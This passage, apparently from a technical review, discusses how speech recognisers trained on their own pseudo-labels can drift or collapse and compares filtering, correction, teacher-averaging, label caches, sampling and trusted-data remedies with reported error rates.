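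Suppose $\gamma$ is 1.5. In the eleven-word sentence, the correct fourth word had a probability of 80% and EOS had 20%. EOS would need $0.8^{1.5}$, or about 72%, so the search can't stop there. At the true end of the sentence, EOS has 80% and every other token has at most 20%, so EOS needs no more than 9% and the search can stop.

The rule is weaker where the recogniser gives no next word a high probability, for example because of noise or an unfamiliar name. If the most probable token has a probability of only 30%, EOS needs just 16% to pass. The rule also fails once EOS is the most probable token in the wrong place, which a self-training loop can cause.

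Two further rules remove recordings after the search. One discards a transcript that repeats any sequence of four tokens more than twice. The other discards a recording if the search ends without a complete transcript, as can happen when EOS never passes the threshold. Truncation is harder to recognise from the text alone than looping is. Both rules would keep a transcript cut short to "She walked very fast", for example, because it is a good sentence with no repetition.

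Kahn and colleagues also compared three ways of producing labels. The stable search in the table adds the EOS threshold and a limit on the recogniser's attention.

| Labelling method | Label WER | Student WER, clean | Student WER, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no language model | 14.45% | 12.27% | 33.42% |
| Simple beam search with language model | 12.15% | 9.73% | 29.77% |
| Stable beam search with language model | 8.25% | 9.55% | 28.91% |

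The stable search removed about a third of the label errors left by the simple one, but the student improved by only 0.18 points on clean speech. The teacher stayed fixed in this comparison. A fixed teacher also made truncated labels almost harmless in Hsu and colleagues' experiment, so the comparison probably understates how much the threshold would help in a loop that keeps updating its labels.

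### Confidence per token

Kahn and colleagues gave each label that passed the rules a confidence score, the recogniser's average log-probability per token without the language model. They then dropped different shares of the lowest-scoring labels.

On clean speech, the rules alone removed 1.8% of the data. Dropping the least confident 10% as well lowered the student's WER by 5.2% relative to no filtering. On the noisier recordings, dropping 60% worked best, lowering the WER by 22.7%. In both cases, filtering more strictly than this made the labels more accurate but the student worse. Stricter filtering left less data, and the remaining recordings were probably ones the recogniser already handled well.

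Filtering is less useful when the teacher is better. In *StreamHear*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first trained the teacher on human transcripts of company earnings calls, then used it to label more calls for a separate student. The teacher's labels had a WER of 7.7%. Training the student on the most confident 25%, 50% and 75% of them gave WERs of 6.92%, 6.83% and 6.72%, and training it on all of them gave 6.63%.

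They conclude that quantity mattered more than quality. But their experiment doesn't include random subsets of the same sizes, so the confidence scores may still have identified the better labels. *Better Semi-supervised Learning for Multi-domain ASR Through Incremental Retraining and Data Filtering* (Carofilis, Rangappa and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on call-centre recordings. Students trained on the most confident labels had a WER of 13.8%, compared with 13.9% for those trained on an equal amount chosen at random.

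### Why the score has to allow for length

Some filters use the total log-probability instead of the average. *Federated Domain Adaptation for ASR with Full Self-Supervision* (2022) describes a rule that discards every label with $\log P(\hat{y}) < \theta$, where $\theta$ is a threshold tuned on a small development set. Because the rule does not divide by length, it is much stricter for long transcripts.

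The table shows three invented labels. Every token in the complete transcript has a probability of 90%. The truncated transcript stops after nine such tokens, at a point where EOS has a probability of 5%. Every token in the garbled transcript has a probability of 40%.

| Label | Tokens | Total log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long recording, complete | 60 | −6.32 | −0.11 |
| Long recording, truncated | 10 | −3.94 | −0.39 |
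| Short recording, garbled | 5 | −4.58 | −0.92 |

A threshold of −5 on the total keeps the truncated and garbled labels and discards the complete one, while a threshold of −0.3 per token does the opposite. Filtering by totals therefore gives the student few long recordings, and those it does get are more likely to have truncated labels.

Dividing by length creates a milder problem, because an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many. Suppose one token is a rare name with a probability of 10% and every other token has a probability of 90%. The average log-probability is −0.65 for a four-token transcript and −0.14 for a 60-token one. A threshold of −0.3 would discard the short transcript because of that one name, even if the name is right.

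Park, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Noisy Student Training for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used a score that allows for both effects:

$$s = \frac{S - \mu\ell - \beta}{\sigma\sqrt{\ell}}$$

$S$ is the total score from the beam search, which combines the recogniser and a language model, and $\ell$ is the number of tokens. The constants $\mu$ and $\beta$ are the slope and intercept of a straight line fitted to the scores and lengths of transcripts of development recordings, so $\mu\ell + \beta$ is the expected score for $\ell$ tokens. The constant $\sigma$ measures the spread around the line. If the token scores vary independently, the spread of their sum grows with $\sqrt{\ell}$, so $s$ is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a transcript's score is above or below the expected score.

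For instance, with $\mu = -0.2$, $\beta = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, an average of −0.3 per token gives $s = -0.5$ for a transcript of four tokens and $s = -2$ for one of 64. An average that is ordinary for a short transcript therefore suggests a problem in a long one.

Park and colleagues trained five students in succession, each on labels from the one before, and relaxed the cutoff for $s$ from 1 to 0.5, 0 and −1 before removing it for the last student. A cutoff of 0 removes about half of the labels. With 100 hours of transcribed speech, the WER on the harder test recordings fell from 16.9% to 8.6%. Stronger distortion of the audio and other changes contributed to the improvement, but a faster schedule with only two students, the first with a cutoff of 0 and the second with none, did worse with similar amounts of data. When the first teacher had learned from 960 transcribed hours, relaxing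 the cutoff in stages gave the same result as not filtering.

The score compares a transcript with others of the same length, so it does not measure whether that length suits the recording. In the fourth generation, the recogniser produced a blank transcript for a long development recording, and the blank scored highly. Park and colleagues also refitted the constants for each new teacher on that teacher's own transcripts, so an error that becomes common also changes the expected score.

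To catch a blank transcript that the model is confident in, a filter has to compare it with the recording, as Hsu and colleagues' length window does. In *ReHear*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version that keeps a transcript only if it has between two and five words per second of audio. This filter rejects blanks, but if someone says 40 words in ten seconds, it still accepts a transcript with only 20 of them. It may also reject a complete transcript of a slow speaker.

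### How a confidence filter can strengthen a bias

A confidence filter works if wrong labels have lower confidence than right ones. This can be true on average and false for a particular error. If the filter keeps a share $k_w$ of the labels with that error and a share $k_c$ of the correct ones, it multiplies the odds of the error by

$$r = \frac{k_w}{k_c}$$

This is the same $r$ that compounds from round to round when the teacher changes.

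Suppose 100 recordings contain the surname "Okafor". The recogniser writes "oh cover" in 80 of them, with 70% confidence, and gets the name right in the other 20, with 40% confidence. A filter that removes labels below 50% confidence keeps all 80 wrong labels and removes the 20 correct ones that the student would otherwise have had. The filter may still lower the WER of the labels as a whole, since it also removes many scattered errors.

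Confidence also changes during self-training. In the eleven-word example, the truncated transcript had an average log-probability of −0.57 per token when EOS had a probability of 20%, so a threshold of −0.4 would remove it. If training raises that probability to 50%, the average rises to −0.34 and the filter keeps the transcript, even though truncation is now more likely. Sumit and colleagues' language model also became overconfident when it trained on the more confident half of its answers, though they ran that test only once.

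The clearest evidence from speech comes from research on accents. In *Pseudo2Real*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Whisper, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI, on transcripts the models had produced of English spoken with ten African accents. In one recording, the teacher transcribed "survived" as "as a vif". The student then transcribed "survives" as "is a vice" in a test sentence, though the original model had transcribed that word correctly.

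| Training | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Small |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pseudo-labels | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| Confidence filter | 88.7% | 48.8% |
| Weight correction | 57.7% | 45.0% |
| Human transcripts | 62.6% | 41.0% |

The confidence filter hardly changed the average WER of the smaller model and made the larger one slightly worse. The weight correction uses other accents that have human transcripts. Lin and colleagues trained one copy of the model on those transcripts and another on pseudo-labels for the same recordings. They subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's and added a fraction of the difference to the model trained on the new accents. This can undo an error the teacher makes with both groups of accents, but the correction doesn't always transfer. For Hausa speakers, the larger model's WER rose from 58.2% to 78.0%.

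Filtering labels by confidence didn't prevent poor results on long recordings either. The recogniser USR had filtered its labels with a confidence threshold of 0.8, but it still did badly on long recordings in Haliassos and colleagues' tests.

### Agreement between recognisers

Comparing several recognisers can reveal errors that one recogniser makes with confidence. Kahn and colleagues used this idea without discarding any labels. They trained several recognisers from different random starting weights, had each one label all the recordings, and picked one of the labels for each recording at random in every pass through the data. The student's target stayed the same where the recognisers agreed but varied between passes where they disagreed, so an error made by only one recogniser had less influence.

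This lowered the WER on noisy speech by 13.7% with six recognisers and the rules for loops and unfinished searches. Adding the confidence filter brought the reduction to 27.0%. Both figures are relative to a single unfiltered teacher. On clean test recordings, five recognisers reached a WER of 5.79%, against 6.46% for one teacher. But the recognisers had the same design and learned from the same 100 hours of transcribed speech, so they probably shared some systematic errors.

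Carofilis and colleagues used three recognisers of different designs and discarded recordings on which they disagreed. With $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ for the transcripts and CER for the character error rate between two of them, the rule keeps a recording if

$$\frac{\text{CER}(T_1,T_2) + \text{CER}(T_1,T_3) + \text{CER}(T_2,T_3)}{3} < 5\%$$

On 100 hours of telephone conversations with human transcripts, the filter kept 17.7 hours, whose labels had a word error rate (WER) of 5.6%, compared with 22.9% for the full set. Filtering improved the student models much less. After four rounds on call-centre speech, their WER was 10.8% with the agreement filter and 11.3% with random selection. On telephone conversations, the figures were 11.6% and 11.9%, and training on human transcripts of the same amount of audio gave 11.2%.

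One reason may be that recognisers agree mostly on easy recordings. The filter also shifts the mix slightly towards shorter recordings. Those it kept averaged about 3.4 seconds, against 3.8 seconds for the full set, based on the published hours and counts. Another filter in the same paper, which needs less computation, keeps only transcripts that mention a person, place or organisation. Those recordings averaged about 6 seconds, presumably because a longer recording is more likely to include a name.

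Requiring models to agree on a label can discard much of the data. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts a transcript of a child's conversation only if two versions of Whisper produce the same text and GPT-5 finds nothing odd in it. For Dutch, the method accepted only 40.5% of the data, and 2.6% of the accepted transcripts contained an error. A looser method, with one recogniser and GPT-5, accepted 79.4% of the data, but 11.1% of the accepted transcripts contained an error. For English conversations, the stricter method accepted only 21.0% of the data.

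The check for oddities has its own bias, because children repeat words and make grammatical mistakes, and a correct transcript of such speech looks wrong. For read speech, Lathouwers and colleagues compared the transcripts with the text the child was supposed to read, although the Dutch children had misread more than half of the items. A recogniser trained on the transcripts these filters keep would have few examples of children's mistakes to learn from.

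Agreement between recognisers is weakest as evidence of a correct transcript when they are closely related. *Typhoon ASR Real-time* (2026) describes a Thai speech project that transcribes each recording with three Thai versions of Whisper-Large and keeps any transcript that at least two of them produce. If none match, the system uses the transcript from one preferred model. Two of these models could easily make the same error inherited from Whisper, and the system would then keep the faulty transcript.

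The transcripts being compared can even come from the same recogniser. *Improving Noisy Student Training on Non-target Domain Data for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) compares the transcripts a recogniser produces with and without a language model, and filters on the difference. This improved results by 10.4% over no filtering. The filter should catch a transcript that the language model has cut short, but not one that the recogniser cuts short by itself.

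Filtering can also be worthwhile when it doesn't improve accuracy. *Efficient Data Selection for Domain Adaptation of ASR Using Pseudo-Labels* (2025) combines agreement, name detection and a prediction of each transcript's word error rate (WER). It cut 7,500 hours of call-centre recordings to 100 hours with a similar final WER of about 12.3%, so the main benefit was less computation.

### Correcting labels with a second model

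A filter throws away the audio along with the bad label. Correction keeps the audio and tries to repair the text. Prakash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM*, compared three ways to combine the output of three recognisers:

- **Voting:** the recognisers vote on each stretch of text where they disagree. If all three differ, the text comes from the one that agrees best with the others overall.
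- **Text correction:** a small language model reads the transcripts, with the disagreements marked, and writes a corrected version.
- **Audio correction:** a language model that also processes sound does the same with the recording as an additional input.

On 1,410 hours of customer-service calls, labels from the best single recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 14.5%. The rate was 14.4% with voting, 11.6% with text correction and 9.3% with audio correction. New recognisers trained on the voted, text-corrected and audio-corrected labels had average WERs of 10.5%, 9.5% and 9.1% over four test sets, compared with 9.3% when trained on human transcripts.

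The correctors were trained on 289 hours of human-transcribed calls from the same collection, so their corrections added trusted information. Adding those hours directly to the ordinary recognisers' training data lowered their WER by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which suggests that the hours were more useful for training the correctors. On audiobooks, combining the three recognisers' outputs made the labels worse. One recogniser's own labels had a WER of 1.1%, compared with about 1.9% after voting or audio correction and 2.8% after text correction. That recogniser had been trained on the audiobooks, so it was an unusually strong baseline.

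*ReHear* puts correction inside a self-training loop. In each round, Whisper transcribes both the labelled and the unlabelled recordings. A speech-and-text model with about three billion parameters learns from the labelled ones to turn Whisper's transcript and the audio into the human transcript. It then corrects the labels for the other recordings, and Whisper trains on the result. *ReHear* reports these WERs on test recordings after up to three rounds:

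| Training data | Earnings calls | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts only | 6.76% | 9.66% |
| With unfiltered pseudo-labels | 8.02% | 16.52% |
| With rule-filtered pseudo-labels | 7.59% | 11.00% |
| With corrected pseudo-labels | 6.34% | 9.45% |
| With corrected and filtered pseudo-labels | 6.35% | 9.35% |

The rules in the third row include the limits on words per second and a minimum confidence of 0.95. They prevented most of the damage on meetings, but the student still did worse than with no pseudo-labels. With correction, it did slightly better than with no pseudo-labels.

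The corrector needed the audio. When it saw only the text, the WER on earnings calls was 7.74%. A language model can make a transcript more fluent, but it can't recover words that nothing in the text hints at. Similarly, *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation* (2026) found that filters that used the audio generally chose better labels than one based only on how probable the text was.

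The filter for corrections in *ReHear* guards against invented text, but it can also reject restored text and let truncated labels through. It accepts a correction only if the correction is 0.95 to 1.15 times as long as Whisper's transcript. Suppose Whisper wrote 20 of the 40 words in a recording. If the corrector restores the other 20, the ratio is 2 and the filter discards the recording, but if the corrector changes nothing, the ratio is 1 and the truncated label passes.

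On earnings calls, the WER fell from 8.98% to 6.48% in the first round and 6.35% in the second, then rose to 6.77% by the fifth. Lowering the learning rate and the number of passes in each round reduced the later rise.

### Five filters on police radio

Police radio is a hard test because the starting labels are so poor. Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, used about 24 hours of training audio each from Baltimore and Chicago. They trained Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, another open recogniser, on their own transcripts under five conditions:

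- **Unfiltered:** only obvious loops removed.
- **Log-probability:** labels with an average below −1 per token removed.
- **STAR:** nearly all labels kept, but each token weighted by the recogniser's probability and attention.
- **Language-model judge:** labels removed if Llama 3, given a description of police radio, rated the text implausible.
- **Oracle:** labels with a true WER above 20% removed, using human transcripts.

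The oracle isn't available in practice, but it shows what a very good filter could achieve. These are the test WERs, averaged over three runs for each filter:

| Filter | Qwen3, Baltimore | Whisper, Baltimore | Qwen3, Chicago | Whisper, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 36.1% | 36.9% | 34.4% | 43.5% |
| Unfiltered | 36.0% | 38.6% | 31.5% | 39.9% |
| Log-probability | 35.6% | 37.6% | 31.5% | 39.4% |
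| STAR | 37.2% | 43.2% | 31.9% | 43.2% |
| Judge | 35.0% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Oracle | 32.8% | 35.2% | 27.0% | 35.7% |

The judge did best among the usable filters, achieving between a fifth and a half of the oracle's improvement over unfiltered labels. That ranking depends partly on how the scoring treats numbers, which are common in police codes. In the table, "ten four" and "10-4" count as the same. Without that adjustment, Whisper did better with STAR than with the judge in both cities.

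Chaparala and colleagues conclude that the recognisers' own confidence is a poor guide to such unfamiliar audio. Their log-probability test was lenient, though. An average of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%, and the filter removed less than two hours of audio in every case. It still caught some extreme failures. For Whisper in Chicago, removing 6% of the audio lowered the label WER from 61.8% to 41.3%, so the discarded transcripts probably contained many more words than the speakers had said.

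The oracle's advantage doesn't depend on a very strict limit. When the oracle accepted labels with a WER of up to 40%, Qwen3 reached a WER of 33.9% in Baltimore and 28.6% in Chicago, which was better than with the judge and took fewer hours of audio. A larger judge didn't help overall, and more detailed instructions, which included the length of the recording, lowered the WER by only about half a point.

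The judge accepted more labels each time the procedure was repeated, even though the accepted labels became less accurate. Over three rounds in Chicago, it accepted 18.2, 19.7 and then 20.6 hours of Qwen3's labels, while their WER rose from 28.9% to 31.0% and then 33.1%. The same happened in Baltimore. Chaparala and colleagues suggest that the transcripts were becoming more plausible without becoming more accurate. The test WER still improved in both cities, by less than half a point.

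Exchanging labels between the recognisers helped more. When Whisper trained on Qwen3's labels, filtered by the same judge, its WER fell to 35.5% in Baltimore and 35.4% in Chicago. The Chicago figure is slightly better than the one Whisper reached by training on its own labels selected by the oracle. Qwen3 also gained from Whisper's labels in Baltimore, where the two had started out about equally accurate, and its WER reached 33.7%. In Chicago, where Whisper was much weaker, Qwen3 did worse with Whisper's labels (32.6%) than with its own (30.5%).

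## Slowing the teacher and adding outside information

Filtering changes which labels the student learns from. Other methods keep the labels but change the training loop. Some make the student's errors reach the teacher more slowly, and others add information from outside the model.

In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, a recogniser that relabelled its data at every step collapsed without the length window, while a fixed teacher did not collapse but never improved. Most later methods for speech aim to update the teacher at a rate between these two.

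### Averaging past versions of the student

One way to slow the teacher is to make it a running average of the student's weights. Manohar, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2021), in *Kaizen*, used the rule

$$\xi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\xi + \alpha\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $\xi$ for the teacher's, and $\alpha$ is a small number. The teacher stays fixed if $\alpha$ is 0 and copies the student if $\alpha$ is 1. With $\alpha = 0.001$, one bad update to the student moves the teacher only a thousandth as far.

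The delay has a *half-life*, the number of updates after which a past student's contribution to the average has halved. If the teacher changes every $\Delta$ updates, the half-life is

$$\tau = -\Delta\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Manohar and colleagues varied both settings on British English videos, with ten hours of transcribed speech and 75,000 hours without transcripts:

| $\alpha$ | Updates between teacher changes | Half-life in updates | Training |
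|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 7 | Failed almost at once |
| 0.001 | 1 | 693 | Failed |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 2,409 | Stable |
| 0.00025 | 1 | 2,772 | Stable |
| 0.001 | 10 | 6,928 | Stable |

The half-life predicts the outcome better than either setting alone. When it was too short, the recogniser drifted towards labels that were easy to predict and eventually output only silence or blanks.

With a suitable half-life, the moving teacher did much better than a fixed one. The word error rate on test videos was 22.7% with the moving teacher, 25.5% with the fixed one, and 22.4% for a recogniser trained on 650 hours of human transcripts. With only one transcribed hour, the rates were 35.3% with the moving teacher and 54.8% with the fixed one. Replacing the teacher outright every 1,000 updates worked nearly as well, giving 23.4% in the first comparison and 36.7% with one transcribed hour.

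*Momentum Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Speech Recognition* describes the same kind of teacher but derives $\alpha$ from $w$, the share of the teacher that should still come from the starting model after one pass through the data. With $K$ updates per pass, $w = (1-\alpha)^K$. The experiments used $w = 0.5$, which gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.0002 when $K = 3{,}000$.

In the hardest test, a recogniser trained on audiobooks had to adapt to recorded talks that had no transcripts. Its WER fell from 33.2% to 26.0% with fixed labels and to 17.6% with the moving teacher. Training on human transcripts gave 12.8%. Refreshing the labels four times during an equally long run gave 21.3%. With $w = 0$, where the student labels its own data, training failed in two of the settings tested. Values of $w$ close to 1 also gave worse results, because the teacher hardly improved.

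### Keeping a cache of older labels

Likhomanenko and colleagues' slimIPL delays the labels instead of the weights. It keeps a cache of $C$ batches of recordings with their pseudo-labels. At each update on unlabelled speech, the student trains on a random batch from the cache. With probability $p$, slimIPL then replaces that batch with a new one labelled by the current model. Otherwise, the batch stays in the cache with its old labels.

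On average, the model therefore trains on a batch $1/p$ times, and the batch stays in the cache for $C/p$ such updates. With the usual settings for ten hours of transcribed speech, $C = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.1$, that is ten uses over about 10,000 updates.

With ten transcribed hours, relabelling after every update had failed, but the cache kept training stable even for $C = 10$. Larger caches lowered the WER on clean development recordings, from 17.8% for ten batches to 13.0% for 100 and 11.4% for 1,000. With 100 transcribed hours, the size of the cache made almost no difference.

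A moving-average teacher also prevented the failure, with a WER of 13.0%. Unlike the moving-average teacher, the cache doesn't require storing a second network. Likhomanenko and colleagues found no benefit from combining the two methods, but Manohar and colleagues did. With ten hours of transcribed speech and 54,000 hours of unlabelled speech, the combination reached 8.8% on the harder test recordings, while each method alone reached about 10%.

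### What a delay can't fix

A delay helps most with temporary errors. If one unlucky batch makes the student end its outputs too early, later batches and the trusted labels can correct this before it affects the teacher much. A delay helps less with a preference that acts at every update, because the teacher eventually follows the student.

Suppose a selection step doubles the odds of short outputs, so $r = 2$, and the student copies its labels immediately. Suppose also that averaging the weights averages the log-odds of a short output. Each update then multiplies the teacher's odds by $r^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the share of short outputs grows from 5% to 50% in about 4,250 updates. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the same growth takes about 42,500 updates. Manohar and colleagues trained for 150,000 to 500,000 updates, so in this simplified case neither delay would keep the share below 50%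 until training ended.

In some of their runs, replacing the teacher less often also postponed failure. When the student replaced the teacher every 100 updates, training soon failed. Replacement every 1,000 updates delayed the failure until about 58,000 updates, when the recogniser had processed a million hours of audio. Replacement every 10,000 updates kept training stable but slowed progress.

In the experiment with silent telephone clips, Likhomanenko and colleagues used a cache of 1,000 batches, but the empty labels still multiplied until the researchers removed the clips. A delay also can't correct the bias that the first teacher already has. With a very slow teacher, that bias remains in the labels for most of the training.

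### Soft labels that collapse

Whether the labels are soft or hard also affects how easily this loop fails. In Arazo and colleagues' image experiments, soft labels worked better. Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR*, expected the same for speech but found that hard labels worked better.

The recognisers used CTC. The hard label was the transcript, and the soft label was the full set of letter and blank probabilities for every slice of the recording. With 100 hours of transcribed speech and a cache of 100 batches, training was stable with hard labels, but with soft labels the probability of a blank rose in every slice until the recogniser predicted only blanks.

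A cache ten times as large stabilised the soft labels, but the word error rate on the harder test recordings was 9.5%, compared with 8.2% for hard labels with the small cache. With ten hours of transcribed audio, the researchers couldn't train on soft labels alone.

In a recogniser that had collapsed completely, the loss on the unlabelled speech was zero because teacher and student both predicted blanks everywhere. The recogniser still transcribed its labelled recordings with an error rate of a few percent, because it had memorised them. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on the labelled training data would have revealed the collapse.

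A model can also predict an empty hard label perfectly, and slimIPL's hard labels did become empty when there was no cache. Soft labels become empty more easily, and Likhomanenko and colleagues suggest that the loss is the reason. With a hard label, the CTC loss adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread the transcript over the slices. The letters can move from one slice to another, but the whole transcript has to remain. The soft-label loss compares each slice separately and has no term that preserves the whole transcript, so blanks can gradually replace the letters.

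Several tests support this explanation:

- They compared successive labels for the same 200 recordings. Hard labels changed more from slice to slice, but the transcripts they produced changed less. In the runs that collapsed, the transcripts became inconsistent before the individual slices did.
- Entropy bonuses and limits on the share of blanks only slowed the collapse.
- Removing the labelled recordings after the initial training didn't prevent it, so a conflict between the two losses wasn't the cause.
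- Adding a hard-label loss with a weight of 10% helped most. It made training possible with ten transcribed hours, although some blended runs still began to fail near the end.

Training on soft labels was stable when the teacher was fixed. The word error rate on the harder development set fell from 18% to about 14% after one round and 13% after a second. The collapse therefore requires the feedback from continuous relabelling, as in Hsu and colleagues' experiment.

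The hard-label runs also used a different loss, so the tests don't fully separate the effect of the loss from that of the labels. But the result may explain a disagreement about how slow a teacher has to be. Manohar and colleagues' half-life experiments used soft labels, and a half-life of 693 updates was too short. The slimIPL experiment with an averaged teacher used hard labels and was stable with the same half-life.

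### Sampling labels at a falling temperature

Recognisers usually train on transcripts alone before self-training begins. Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start*, tried to skip this phase, partly because running it for too long can make the final recogniser worse. With ten hours of transcribed speech, 10,000 initial updates led to a final WER of 14.3%, and 40,000 led to 22.9%, probably because the recogniser had overfitted to the few labelled recordings. In the original slimIPL experiments, a longer initial phase had given better results.

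Without the initial phase, the first labels are almost random and slimIPL often collapses. Berrebbi and colleagues therefore drew each slice's letter or blank at random from the recogniser's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. They lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.1 during training. At 1, the draw follows the probabilities exactly, and near 0 it almost always gives the most probable choice.

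The table combines runs that used 10 or 100 hours of transcribed audio and one of two cache settings, with three runs for each combination. The WERs are from the 10-hour runs with the better cache setting, measured on the harder development recordings.

| Labels | Failed runs | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 3 of 12 | 21.4% |
| Sampled, temperature 0.1 | 3 of 12 | 21.2% |
| Sampled, temperature 1 | 0 of 12 | 31.2% |
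| Sampled, temperature from 1 to 0.1 | 0 of 12 | 20.1% |

Berrebbi and colleagues attribute the stability to noise in the labels, which keeps the recogniser from putting all its probability on an empty transcript. The zero-gradient proof may also help explain it, since training on exact samples from the recogniser's distribution over transcripts doesn't favour blanks on average. Sampling each slice's output at a temperature of 1 gives such samples, because CTC treats the slices as independent. Always taking the most probable output can favour blanks. The proof applies only roughly here, because the cache reuses older labels and the student is trained on distorted audio.

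Exact samples also contain more errors, which is why the WER is high at a constant temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature during training introduces some selection later, when the recogniser is better and its most probable choice is more often right.

Three failures in 12 runs could partly be chance. A harder test used five updates on pseudo-labels for every update on human transcripts. With ten hours of transcribed audio, sampling was then stable only when combined with a rule that kept a batch in the cache longer if its labels had changed little since the last time. This combination reached 13.3%. However, a recording with an empty label both times hasn't changed, so a batch of such recordings would stay in the cache. In their best version, Berrebbi and colleagues switched the rule off after 130,000 updates, which limits this risk.

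### How many trusted labels are enough?

Sampling and delay change how the model's own outputs are used. Trusted labels add outside information that works against the model's bias. The earlier example of a selection step can show how strong their effect has to be.

Suppose a share $m$ of the training labels is trusted and contains no truncated outputs. The rest are pseudo-labels, and the selection step multiplies the odds of a truncated output by $r$. If the student reproduces the mix exactly, the share $s$ of truncated outputs changes in each round according to

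$$s_{t+1} = (1-m)\,\frac{r\,s_t}{1+(r-1)\,s_t}$$

When truncated outputs are rare, the denominator is close to 1, and each round multiplies their share by about $(1-m)r$. They die out if this number is below 1. If it is above 1, their share settles at

$$s^* = \frac{(1-m)\,r-1}{r-1}$$

The table shows the result for $r = 2$ and a first teacher that truncates 5% of its outputs.

| Trusted share | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
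|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 98.2% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 54.5% | 59.9% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.05% |

With 20% trusted labels, the share of truncated outputs settles at 60%. With 50% trusted labels, which is exactly the threshold, the bias disappears, but slowly. The final level doesn't depend on the initial share of truncated outputs, so a better first teacher only delays reaching it.

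This is only an illustration and doesn't predict how a real system would behave. Its most doubtful assumption is that what the student learns from trusted labels carries over fully to the other inputs. Hsu and colleagues' on-policy recogniser collapsed even though human transcripts had more than half of the nominal weight. The soft-label recogniser was nearly perfect on its labelled recordings but produced nothing for the rest.

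Manohar and colleagues tried adding trusted labels directly, using human transcripts for 10% of the data in each pass, but this didn't improve stability. By the formula, 10% can only offset a preference of up to $r = 1.11$. They suggest another reason: they had at most ten hours of transcripts and so repeated the same few recordings.

The formula also shows why trusted labels work better together with a filter. In local prior matching, the language model could prefer a truncated transcript by a factor of thousands, and no realistic share of trusted labels would offset that. A filter that keeps a share $f$ of the truncated labels and all of the others lowers the factor from $r$ to $fr$. With $r = 2$ and 20% trusted labels, removing just over 37.5% of the truncated labels would be enough.

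Increasing the share of trusted data can have side effects. In the Qwen3 loop, replacing half of the answers with reference answers left the model underconfident.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

Research on *model collapse*, the gradual decline of models trained on the output of earlier models, addresses a similar question about whole training sets. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways to use generated text. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous collection or was added to all the earlier ones, including the original. The researchers then trained a new model on the result and repeated the process.

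With replacement, the models predicted held-out original stories worse in each round, but with accumulation they did as well as the first model or better. The larger training set explained only part of the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still declined, though more slowly. For a model that generated pictures of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared.

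A simple case explains the difference. Suppose each model fits a linear relationship to noisy data from the previous model. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so after $n$ rounds the total is $n$ times that of the first model. With accumulation, the newest data make up only $1/i$ of the set in round $i$, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks as $1/i^2$. The total is then at most

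$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first model, however many rounds follow.

This calculation assumes random errors and no selection among the outputs. A steady preference is harder to contain because the share of original data keeps falling. In the example with $r = 2$, if each round adds as many pseudo-labels as there were trusted labels at the start, about 16% of outputs would be truncated after ten rounds. That is much less than the 98% without trusted labels, but the share would still be rising.

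Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested a mild selection step by generating stories at a temperature of 0.3, which favours probable words. This sped up the decline under replacement, but accumulation still prevented it. Their experiment covered only a few rounds, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not how long their outputs were. The "real" stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" here means only that the text came from outside the loop.

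Later work adds that accumulating synthetic data can harm a model even when it prevents collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites results in which the final model was worse than one trained on real data alone. It also describes an alternative that adds only the newest model's output to the real data, which avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the decline to a gradual loss of information about the real data, and lists adding fresh real data in each round as another remedy.

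### Repeated training of OLMo-2

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used tiny models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used larger ones, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They came from OLMo-2, a family of open language models whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens of text and then trained on them. It started each passage from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of an original document. Apart from those openings, the training data for these rounds contained no original text.

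The average score on six standard tests fell in every version. With text written from scratch, it fell from 59.9 to 58.6 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the larger one. The losses are small, but a billion tokens is also little training for such models.

Nakamura and colleagues trained the same models on a billion tokens of human-collected text to check whether further training was the problem. The larger model scored 65.3 or 65.1, depending on the collection, compared with 64.5 after one round of training on its own text. The control for the smaller model is less useful because its score jumped by 6.4 points with one collection, about half of that from a single reading test, and the paper doesn't explain the jump.

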